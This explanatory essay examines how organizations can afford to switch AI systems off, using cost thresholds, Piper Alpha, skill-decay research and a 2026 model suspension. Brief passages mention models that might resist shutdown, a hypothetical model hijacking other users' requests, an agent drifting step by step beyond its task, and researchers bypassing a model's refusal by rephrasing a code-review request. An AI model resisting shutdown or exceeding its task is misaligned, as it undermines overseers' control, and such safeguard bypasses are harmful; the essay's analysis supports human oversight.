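# Rehearsing AI shutdown so that organizations can afford to switch systems off

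## What decides whether an organization switches off an AI system?

Many organizations now use an AI component, meaning a model or an agent built on one, for part of the daily work that people would otherwise do. Such a component can go wrong badly enough that someone should stop it, for instance by paying out money in error. The standard safeguard is a kill switch, which is any way of quickly stopping or restricting the component, from a software setting to cutting the power. A kill switch helps only if somebody uses it, and using it becomes disruptive once other work depends on the component. Shutdown readiness is the ability to withstand that disruption, so that people will stop a system when they should.

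In September 2026 the home insurer Hippo launched an AI workflow for handling claims. According to Beinsure's *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (2026), Hippo designed it so that current staff could handle 30 to 35% more claims. If the business grows by that much, an administrator could presumably still disable the workflow in seconds, but roughly a quarter of the claims would then have nobody to handle them, and the claimants may be living in damaged homes. Farmers, another insurer, would be better placed to switch its AI off. Davis (2026), in *How Farmers used AI to free up 16.4 million agent hours*, reports that AI cut its agents' servicing workload by 35% without cutting roles, so the people who used to do the work could take it back if their new duties leave them time.

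### Means, authority and willingness

To stop a component, an organization needs a technical way to do it, a person with the authority to do it, and the willingness to go through with it. It can have any of these without the others.

Switching off an AI system is usually technically easy. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. He thinks a worldwide cutoff is almost impossible, but an insurer with a faulty claims system only needs a local one. Agents can also be cut off because, as Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a model only emits requests, and ordinary software carries them out. Revoking that software's passwords and digital keys blocks the action whatever the model produces. Whether a model would resist shutdown is a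 separate question, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Researchers cannot yet answer it for systems designed to evade people, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

Authority determines who may shut down which system, and whose objections they can override. The person who sees the danger is often not the person entitled to act on it. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of the unit order one. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) similarly asked AI developers to write a response plan that names who decides. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests during the night. By five in the morning, the security team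 understands what is happening but the chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down alone, as the plan allows.

People may be unwilling to stop a machine even when the button is within reach. On February 27, 2026, an escalator at a Boston-area station caught a man's clothing and began to choke him. Perez recounts that riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may press. The man died ten days later. Trained professionals can also fail to act. Airline pilots are required to break off an unstable approach to the runway and go around, but they do so in only about 3% of cases.

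Organizations often have a better excuse for their reluctance when the system is an AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organization that keeps its legal authority and physical access but finds stopping harder and harder because it has no workable alternative. Vermeer says more bluntly that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch".

An organization may be willing to switch off an AI system but lack the means or authority to do so. Perez had two language models code about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in about 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. An organization that has neither a working switch nor a person authorized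 to use it should fix that before addressing its willingness to stop a system.

### Degrees of stopping

There are degrees of stopping an AI system, and the milder ones leave much of its work running. An insurer could limit use by letting the claims component handle only small claims or a fixed number an hour. It could remove one feature or tool, such as the power to issue payments, while the component keeps reading documents and drafting letters. It could return to an older model whose faults it knows. More drastically, it could suspend the service until someone finds the fault, or withdraw it permanently.

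In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues drew up an early list of ways to restrict a deployed AI model, for developers who control access by serving the model through an interface. Most of these restrictions are unenforceable once a developer has released the model's weights for anyone to download. A developer can block particular users or admit only approved ones, cap how often anyone calls the model, restrict its capabilities, prohibit high-stakes uses, or shut it down. Shutdown can range from pulling the model off the market to destroying it, and a developer can also ban its return until independent reviewers approve. The list has aged fairly well because it already includes limits on autonomy and tool use. Its most practical item may be the approved-user list, which lets a developer cut off the general public while an ambulance service keeps its access.

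An organization that stops an AI system chooses where in the technology to act and, separately, how much to stop. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts interventions into levels that run from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with technical control there, who may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. At each level, the intervention owner can act narrowly or broadly. On the network, it can block one address or cut the links between many. In the infrastructure, it can disconnect one chip or a whole data center; *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches among the controls available there. A company that rents its model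 from a developer controls only the levels nearest to itself, such as its own settings, accounts and network. For anything deeper, it has to contact the intervention owner, so it needs to know who that is.

CSET advises looking for the least disruptive intervention, or combination of interventions, that will halt the incident. A limited intervention may not be enough. In the night-time scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, an automatic limit first cuts off everyone except a few essential users, but about 15% of those users' requests still get the strange answers.

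### The stop threshold

How likely must harm be before stopping is worth it? Let p be the probability that the component causes harm if it runs on, H the harm that stopping would avert, in dollars, and C the shutdown cost, meaning everything the organization loses by stopping. Running on costs p × H on average. Stopping costs C whether or not any harm was on its way. Stopping therefore pays when

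p × H > C, which is the same as p > C / H.

The ratio C/H is the stop threshold. Meteorologists use the same rule, called the cost-loss model, to decide when a forecast justifies precautions. *Predictability and economic value* traces it back to Ångström in 1922. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

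In an invented example, stopping an AI component would avert $20 million of harm. If the shutdown cost is $4 million, the threshold is 20%, and managers who weigh the expected harm against that cost will keep the component running at a 15% chance of disaster. If the shutdown cost is $0.5 million, the threshold is 2.5%.

H includes only the harm that a stop would still prevent, so as damage accumulates, H shrinks and the threshold rises. H should also include harm to outsiders. An organization that bears a quarter of the $20 million and ignores the rest works with an H of $5 million, which raises its threshold from 20% to 80%. Dollars understate a loss that would kill people or destroy the company. *Predictability and economic value* therefore replaces money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person deciding, which lowers the threshold for ruinous harms.

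The same arithmetic applies to partial stops. Suppose that removing the payment tool costs $0.2 million and averts $12 million of the $20 million harm, while full suspension costs $4 million and averts all of it. Removing the tool is worthwhile once p exceeds about 1.7%. Full suspension costs a further $3.8 million and averts a further $8 million, so it is worthwhile only if p exceeds 47.5%. Between those two figures, removing only the tool is the best choice, provided that it works.

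The analogy with weather doesn't hold for p. Forecasters can check a whole season of probabilities against the actual weather, but hardly anyone running an AI component has a comparable record, so p will often be little better than an informed guess. An organization can, however, estimate C beforehand and lower it.

### What makes up the shutdown cost

The shutdown cost has four parts:

C = (loss per hour × hours off) + switching work + restart work + damage to relations.

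Loss per hour is the value of the work that goes undone, and it grows as an organization comes to rely on the component. The person who stops the component seldom controls how many hours it stays off. The outage lasts until someone has found the fault and the component meets its restart criteria, the conditions the organization set in advance for switching it back on. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, ideally with outside testers involved. That is sensible, but it means that whoever switches the model off commits everyone else to an outage of unknown length.

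Switching work consists of handing over the system's tasks. Perez notes that a halted agent leaves behind tasks it had scheduled and instructions it had sent. Somebody has to close each of them. Restart work includes testing the repaired component and clearing the backlog. Damage to relations includes losing customers to competitors during the outage and harming the standing of the manager who has to explain the outage to senior management.

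Some famous early shutdowns caused almost no disruption. Microsoft pulled the chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because of its toxic output, and Meta pulled the science model Galactica after three days in 2022 because it produced false information. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been out long enough for others to build much on it, and they worry that companies will be less willing to pull a model that many applications depend on.

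Fallbacks and shutdown drills both lower C. A fallback is whatever does all or part of the AI component's work while the component is off. A shutdown drill is a planned exercise in which staff switch the component off, or treat it as off, and work without it. Both cost money, which the organization has to weigh against the saving. The table splits the two invented values of C for a 60-hour outage into parts, which are also invented.

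| Part of the shutdown cost | No fallback | Rehearsed fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per hour × 60 hours | $50,000 × 60 = $3.0 million | $4,000 × 60 = $0.24 million |
| Switching work | $0.3 million | $0.06 million |
| Restart work | $0.2 million | $0.1 million |
| Damage to relations | $0.5 million | $0.1 million |
| Total (C) | $4.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Stop threshold, with H at $20 million | 20% | 2.5% |

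Most of the difference comes from the first line. A fallback that handles nearly all the work makes even a long outage tolerable, so nobody needs to rush the repair.

### Why weak warnings make cheap shutdown matter

Early warnings rarely bring p anywhere near a threshold of 20%. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told Hall that people might have to decide whether to stop a system before they have all the information. Perez describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step looks like grounds for stopping it.

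Even a fairly accurate alarm is weak evidence of a problem when the problem is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a component goes seriously wrong in one week out of 200, and that a monitor raises the alarm in 90% of bad weeks and 10% of good ones. Over 2,000 weeks, the 10 bad weeks produce 9 alarms and the 1,990 good weeks produce 199. So when the alarm sounds, the chance that something is seriously wrong is 9 in 208, or about 4.3%.

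Even when nobody is reckless, the cost of a shutdown can decide whether the organization stops the system. If a shutdown costs $0.5 million, the organization stops at once. If it costs $4 million, the organization keeps the system running and waits for better evidence. A alarm from a second, independent monitor of the same quality would then raise p to about 29%, above the original 20% threshold. But if half the harm has already happened by then, only $10 million is left to avert, so the threshold rises to 40% and the organization still does not stop.

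If an organization acts on weak warnings, most of its stops will be unnecessary. In the example, an organization that stops at every first alarm makes 199 unnecessary stops and 9 useful ones. At $0.5 million each, the 208 stops cost $104 million, less than the $180 million of harm they avert. At $4 million each, they would cost $832 million, far more than the harm averted. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that operators who see too many false alarms start to assume every alert is false. They suggest a low threshold for gentle measures, such as filtering outputs, and a high threshold for shutdown.

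A sound threshold helps only if people act on it. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate q, the probability that someone acts on a warning, to the weather version of the rule. In the notation used here, the expected cost after a warning is q × C + (1 − q) × p × H. If staff act on only half of the 208 alarms, the total cost rises from $104 million to $142 million.

A low C should raise q, but the escalator riders could have pressed a button with almost no effort and still did not. After the man's death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped a second person, and this time, Perez reports, it stopped within about two minutes. Pressing the button took no less effort in July than in February, so a lower C does not explain the quicker stop. This is a single case, though, and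 the second person may have been luckier in the bystanders.

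## Why do organizations keep running systems they could stop?

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents that Perez retained from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms, nobody stopped the system. Perez coded 340 of these as cases where a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but unavailable, either because nobody had the legal authority to order one (506) or because nobody had built the technology (126). He found no incident in which stopping was impossible even in principle.

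Organizations seldom stopped a system voluntarily. Private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing a product, account for 76 of the 241 stops, or about 6% of all the incidents. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off 34 systems, and an automatic cutoff worked in only 32 cases. Similar incidents can be classified differently, though. Perez counted it as a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but not when a shopping mall docked its security robots within days of one running into a small child, because the harm at the mall was already complete.

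The figure of 340 is less reliable than it looks. The two language models that coded the incidents agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.32, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. In 273 of the 972 cases, one model chose "available but not used" and the other chose "possible but absent". Cases that Perez's rules could not settle went into "available but not used" by default, which may account for a good part of the 340. He also rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen for their difficulty, and changed five of them. The database also overrepresents failures, since a stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news.

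Nobody classified the incidents by motive either. People who left a stop unused may have found it too expensive, but they may equally have missed the harm, disputed it or not cared about it. One of Perez's cases suggests that cost can matter little. American courts kept using COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, for years after journalists documented its racial skew. Judges had managed without such scores before, so dropping it would presumably have been cheap. Perez argues that the program stayed in use because it had become part of the court process and no institution had the job of suspending or withdrawing it. The incident data therefore establish that stops go unused, but not that the cost of shutdown is the reason.

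### Piper Alpha

After the Piper Alpha disaster, investigators asked why people on two neighboring oil platforms had not stopped pumping. An explosion hit Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, on the evening of July 6, 1988, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. The neighboring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent their oil into the same pipeline to shore. An emergency valve on Piper Alpha apparently failed to close tightly, so as long as Claymore and Tartan kept pumping, their oil could flow backward onto the burning platform.

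Tartan kept pumping oil for about 40 minutes after the first explosion on Piper Alpha, and Claymore for about an hour. According to Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018), the explosion happened at about 22:00, and shutdown began at about 22:40 on Tartan and 23:00 on Claymore. Meanwhile, the oil fed a fire directly beneath Piper Alpha's gas pipes, the first of which burst at 22:20. Macleod and Richardson think stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, but emptying the gas lines would not have, because there was too little time.

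*Rammebetingelser som bakenforliggende faktorer for ulykker*, a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reconstructs that hour on Claymore from the findings of Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry. Claymore's manager learned of the explosion within minutes. At about 22:15 his operations superintendent, Davidson, told him he wanted to shut the main oil line. The pressure in the pipeline was steady, so the manager kept producing. Davidson raised the matter again at 22:20 and at 22:30, by which time he had heard that there were men in the water. The manager still believed that Piper Alpha's fire pumps would get the blaze under control. He began the shutdown at about 23:00, only after speaking to his superiors on shore.

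The manual of Occidental, the company that operated both Claymore and Piper Alpha, let Claymore's manager stop production on his own initiative. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* nevertheless gives the common account, in which the crews of the two neighboring platforms did not feel empowered to shut down without instructions from shore. The manual also expected the stricken platform to tell its neighbors when to shut down, but the explosion had wrecked Piper Alpha's control room. The manager testified that he would have stopped if Piper Alpha had asked him to. According to SINTEF, a serious accident on Piper Alpha in 1984, when nobody asked Claymore to stop, also influenced him.

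Cullen concluded that the manager did not want to take responsibility for stopping production and stopped it only on orders from shore. The manager maintained that the decision was his own. It's less clear how much money mattered. SINTEF lists economics among the reasons for the delay, but the only concrete sign that money mattered came after the decision, when Claymore's staff chose a controlled ten-minute shutdown over an immediate one to avoid trouble with the compressors.

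An unnecessary stop would have cost little compared with the disaster. At its peak in 1979, Piper Alpha was the most productive platform in the world, and a speaker at a National Academies workshop valued its output at $5 million a day, or roughly $210,000 an hour. An hour of Claymore's production was presumably worth less, and the oil could still have been produced later. Macleod and Richardson put the financial losses from the disaster at about £2 billion. Not all of that loss could have been prevented, but preventing even a small part of it would have justified a stop that was unlikely to be needed.

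So Piper Alpha suggests that people hesitate even when a shutdown costs little. It is only weak evidence that high costs keep systems running. Cullen blamed much of the hesitation on a lack of practice. Senior staff on Claymore and Tartan had never trained for a disaster on a neighboring platform, and Davidson had never taken part in a drill of emergency communications. Cullen thought regular drills would have prevented many of the misunderstandings and delays. This can't be tested, but he had heard the witnesses, and he formally recommended that linked platforms have procedures for shutting down in each other's emergencies.

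### Whose costs and whose harm?

Keeping a system running can make sense for an organization even when it is bad for everyone else. In the earlier example, shutdown costs $4 million and the harm would cost $20 million, so shutdown is worthwhile for society when the probability of harm exceeds 20%. For an organization that pays for only a quarter of the harm, the threshold is 80%. If the probability is between 20% and 80%, its managers can calculate correctly and still run a system that ought to be off.

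An organization can also stop a system too early, because it may not count what its customers lose when the service stops. If the shutdown costs customers a further $6 million, society's threshold rises to ($4 million + $6 million) / $20 million, or 50%. An organization that expects to pay for all the harm but ignores its customers' losses would stop at 20%. This could happen with a system that dispatches ambulances, for example, if its operator fears lawsuits over errors more than complaints about downtime.

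Economists have measured how firms behave when others bear the cost of their decisions, though in industries other than AI. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied Texas after the state required oil and gas producers to post bonds against the cost of cleaning up their wells. Before then, a small producer could escape that cost by going bankrupt. Once producers had to bear more of the risk, many of the small ones left the industry, and the environmental record of the rest improved. Maintaining a well and switching off a claims system are different decisions, but in both, a firm has less reason to act if others bear the losses from inaction.

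Lowering the shutdown cost helps even if the organization still bears only a quarter of the harm. Suppose a rehearsed fallback cuts the shutdown cost, C, to $0.5 million. The organization's threshold for shutting down then falls from 80% to 10%. That is still four times society's new threshold of 2.5%, so the organization would not act on the single alarm in the earlier example, which put the chance of serious trouble at 4.3%. But it would now act at a 15% chance, whereas without the fallback it would have kept the system running even at 75%.

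### Blame for stopping too soon

The person with the switch doesn't personally pay C or H. What they face is blame, either for stopping a system that was fine or for failing to stop one that was not. Call the blame for a needless stop b and the blame for a disaster B. A manager who cares only about blame will stop when

p × B > (1 − p) × b.

After the single alarm, p is 9 in 208, so the manager stops only if a disaster would bring at least 22 times as much blame as a needless stop. A large enough disaster might, but that blame would be spread across the vendor, the engineers and the committee that approved the purchase, whereas blame for a needless stop usually falls on one person. On Claymore, Davidson could urge a shutdown without having to answer for it, but the manager would have had to answer for one.

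Hindsight makes needless stops look like worse decisions than they were. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions, such as a doctor's choice to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision as better when they read that the patient survived than when they read that the patient died, although the doctor had known the same facts in both versions. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam, Ng and colleagues, 2023) replicated the result with a much larger sample. In the earlier example, 199 of 208 stops turn out to be unnecessary. If colleagues judged a manager by outcomes, about 96% of the manager's stops would look wrong, even if the manager followed the best available rule.

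People may also blame a harmful action more than an equally harmful failure to act. *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) describes a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill. In one version he recommends a dish containing something the opponent is allergic to, and in another he says nothing as the opponent orders it. Many people judged the recommendation to be worse. *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) reproduced this result. The evidence that people's choices show the same bias is more mixed. Early experiments suggested that parents would refuse a vaccine even when it was safer than the disease, but *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions* (Connolly and Reb, 2003) found little sign of this bias with improved questions.

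If the asymmetry carries over to AI, it favors leaving the system on, because stopping it is an action and letting it run feels like doing nothing. An organization could reverse that by requiring a named person to approve continued operation, say every morning after an alarm. None of these experiments involved an AI system or a manager with a job to lose, so we can only guess how much they explain.

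### Commitment to a failing course

People who chose a system may find it harder to give up than people who inherited it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course of action because they are responsible for starting it.

The classic experiment is Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive splitting research money between two divisions of a company. Half of them chose which division should get the first $10 million, and the other half learned that a predecessor had chosen. Staw then told them how the chosen division had performed and gave them another $20 million to split. Students who had made the first choice and learned that it had gone badly gave the same division about $13 million on average. The average was below $10 million in every other condition.

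Later results are mixed. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) found little support for the effect in seven comparisons with 365 participants. Some of the comparisons closely copied Staw's experiment, and others were about advertising and product design. But *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and colleagues, 2012) pooled decades of studies and found that responsibility for the original decision does increase escalation on average. The effect is probably real, but it depends too much on circumstances to be relied on in a particular company.

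The best evidence from real organizations comes from banks. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years. When senior managers left, the banks became more likely to admit that loans had gone bad and write them off. The managers who made the loans may have found it too hard to give up on them, or new managers may have taken the losses early so that their predecessors would be blamed. Either way, the executive who championed an AI component is a poor choice as the only person who can switch it off.

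### How reliance raises the shutdown cost

Blame and commitment can discourage an organization from stopping a system as early as the first day of deployment. Reliance takes longer to develop, and it affects C itself. Researchers have measured how people lose skills and how companies lose knowledge, and they have some evidence on users' attachment. The claim that software dependencies and a shortage of suppliers make AI harder to switch off rests mostly on argument and engineers' experience.

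When an organization removes the staff who used to do a job, it loses knowledge that often nobody wrote down, such as which claims need a second look and which contractors overcharge. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegating work to AI does not by itself remove human control, so long as people keep the right to decide and a realistic replacement. But a replacement that exists on paper can stop being realistic without anyone noticing. Benkard (2000) measured a similar loss of know-how in *Learning and Forgetting*, a study of Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner. Lockheed's workers got faster as they built more planes, but the benefit of that experience faded by roughly 40% a year, so when production slowed, each plane again took more labor. An insurer that has not processed claims by hand for two years may have lost skill in the same way, although claims processing is probably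 easier to relearn than building an airliner.

Other software that depends on a system raises C, sometimes without the owner's knowledge. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt, Golovin and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, warns of "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output although nobody told the model's owners. An insurer's fraud team might start reading the claims component's risk scores, and its finance department might use the same scores in a forecast. Switching off the component would then disrupt the fraud team's work and the forecast as well as claims. The person deciding whether to stop it will underestimate C beforehand and may become much more cautious after the first unpleasant surprise. Sculley and colleagues based their warning on experience and did not count how often the problem occurs.

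A shortage of suppliers can lengthen the outage. A company that rents a model from one developer may have tuned its instructions, tests and staff training to that model, so switching to another takes time even if the other is just as good. Perez adds that companies using AI depend on their suppliers more completely than airlines do. An airline employs engineers who understand its planes and can argue with the manufacturer. A bank that rents a model cannot inspect it and must largely accept the developer's account of what went wrong and whether it is fixed, so the length of the outage depends on the developer. Perez bases this argument on the structure of the industry and does not measure outages.

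Users can become attached to a system, so switching it off does more damage to relations with them. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) examines a case in which changing one feature was enough to cause distress. In February 2023 the companion app Replika removed its chatbots' ability to engage in erotic role-play. Many users reacted as if they had lost the companion itself, and their online posts showed signs of grief. Companions are an extreme case, and users are unlikely to grieve for a claims system, but they can also become attached to systems that aren't companions. When OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o in 2025, ChatGPT users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers.

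### Do people lose the skills they would need?

A fallback that relies on people works only if they can still do the job. Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to take over when something unusual happens. But people stay good at a task by doing it, so automation removes the practice they need to take over. They also have to take over when the work is hardest.

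Skills fade without use, some faster than others. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett, Stanush and colleagues, 1998) combined earlier experiments and found that after more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations worse than at the end of training. A drop that large would take an average performer to roughly the bottom tenth of the original group. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Most participants had only recently learned the task, however, so the figure may overstate the loss for someone with twenty years' experience.

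Pilots are the best-studied experts who hand their work to machines. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven, Recker and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away different amounts of automation. The pilots were a little rusty at controlling the plane by hand and reading the instruments, but mostly competent. They had more trouble with mental tasks like keeping track of where the plane was without a map display, working out the next step, and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots who said they usually let their minds wander while the automation flew did worse at these tasks than pilots who followed along.

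Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly chosen pilots from one airline fly a simulated approach by hand. Short-haul pilots, who land several times a day, flew more precisely than long-haul pilots, who may land only a few times a month. The comparison is imperfect because airlines do not assign pilots to routes at random, and long-haul pilots are often older. Still, the result agrees with what Casner and colleagues found, and it suggests that an organization can maintain a skill with fairly modest practice.

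The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths at the end of 2021. Doctors then used the tool in some examinations but not in others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after.

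Before the tool arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found them in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without AI. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the tool caused the whole drop, doctors working without it would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients than they did before it arrived.

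The study had no comparison group of centers that never introduced the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. The workload did change. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, and Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that busier doctors may have found less. The patients may also have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. That is more plausible because even with the tool, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. Trials usually find that such tools raise detection, so something besides lost skill was probably lowering the rate in the second period.

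Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the tool pointing out suspicious spots and looked less carefully when it was off. This matters when planning a shutdown, because doctors with a bad habit might recover within days of the tool going away, while doctors who had lost the skill would need retraining. Budzyń and colleagues could not tell which had happened. A study that kept the tool off for several weeks and tracked the detection rate would help to find out.

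Working with AI can also make people more skilled. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied thousands of customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies. When the assistant went down, agents who had worked with it still resolved problems faster than they had before it was introduced, especially if they had used it for a long time. They seem to have learned from its suggestions. However, the outages were short, and the agents had kept handling conversations themselves, reading each suggestion and deciding whether to send it. An agent whose job the AI had taken over entirely would not have had that chance to learn.

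People who are new to a job may never acquire the skill at all. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at Anthropic, tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by asking 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. The programmers with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those without it, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Within the AI group, those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who let it write the code. The experiment covered only about an hour of learning, so it does not show what happens over a career. But if the effect persists, a company may employ people with the right job title and still have nobody who can take over from the AI.

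These studies make skill loss the best-supported way that reliance raises C, though the evidence is stronger for aviation than for AI. They also suggest that skill loss depends on how people work alongside the machine. A claims handler who reads each case before approving the AI's decision will probably remain a useful fallback for years, but one who has only watched a dashboard may be a poor one, even if they once did the job well.

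### Collingridge's dilemma

Organizations come to rely on a system while they are still learning whether it is dangerous. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Other writers call this Collingridge's dilemma.

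One of his cases was lead in gasoline. Refiners added it to raise the fuel's octane rating, and carmakers designed engines that needed such fuel. Lead had once been optional, but by the time concern grew about its effects on children, the two industries had adapted to each other, and removing it meant changing refineries and engines together.

Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, because the harms that matter most are often the ones nobody predicted. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover quickly that it was wrong, the error does little harm in the meantime, and they can change course quickly and cheaply. He also advised keeping other options alive, even at some expense, so that there is something to switch to.

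Some of the case studies behind his argument fit it imperfectly. Health experts warned about leaded gasoline in the 1920s, when few cars depended on it, and companies sold it anyway. Ignorance was therefore only part of the problem, and being able to reverse a decision at low cost does not help much if those in charge don't want to reverse it. Keeping options open also costs money every year. A company that pays people to process some claims by hand has higher costs than a competitor that does not, and it may never need those people.

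Still, the advice suits AI components because early warnings about them are weak. Suppose the insurer could go back to manual work for $0.5 million in the component's first year. By the third year, with the staff gone and other software depending on the component, the same step would cost $4 million. The single alarm from the earlier example would then justify stopping the component in the first year, but by the third it would justify only a closer look.

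## What happened when AI models were suddenly withdrawn?

Most organizations can only guess how much a shutdown would harm them, because they have never had to work without their AI system. Some found out in 2025 and 2026. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend its two newest models three days after launch, and the US military spent more than seven months removing Anthropic's models from its systems. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, brought it back after protests, and later retired it again. Researchers have also measured how people's work changed when ChatGPT became unavailable in Italy in 2023 and during ordinary outages. Nobody planned any of these events as a shutdown test, so the records are incomplete, and the best measurements come from some of the mildest disruptions.

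### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It gave the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber-defenders under the name Claude Mythos 5. The group belonged to Project Glasswing, an Anthropic program that gives selected organizations early access to models that are unusually good at finding software flaws. Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around Fable's safeguards. When Fable refused to review some code for security problems, they asked it to "fix this code" instead (Stan, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, 2026).

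The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. Perez cites a report by Axios that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Customers had no warning. The trade site The State of AI reports that sessions already running failed with errors and that new requests went to a weaker model.

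This was a mild test of shutdown cost. In three days, hardly anyone could have reorganized a department around Fable 5 or forgotten how they had worked the week before. All the other Claude models kept running, including the recent Opus 4.8, and Fable's safeguards had been diverting sensitive requests to a weaker model since launch, so that route already existed. Most customers therefore lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model. Suppose a team got $11,000 worth of work a day from Fable 5 and could get $10,000 from Opus 4.8. The 19-day suspension would cost that team $19,000. Losing all AI for the same period would cost it $209,000 if nobody could take over the work.

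The replacement came from the same supplier, though, so it was less dependable than it looked. On June 23, during the suspension, several Claude models began returning errors. The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified the problem within six minutes but did not say how many customers the errors affected or for how long.

Nobody seems to have measured what the suspension cost customers, and Anthropic's revenue is a poor guide. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at $16.8 billion for the third quarter, up 45% on the second, which he considers slow by the company's standards. But the third quarter began on July 1, the day Fable 5 came back, so the figure cannot include sales lost during the suspension. The slow growth could reflect lasting damage to customers' trust, but Mowshowitz offers other explanations, such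 as stronger competition and Fable's rules on keeping customer data. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that such government actions could do "significant reputational harm" (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026), but that is a standard kind of warning and not an estimate.

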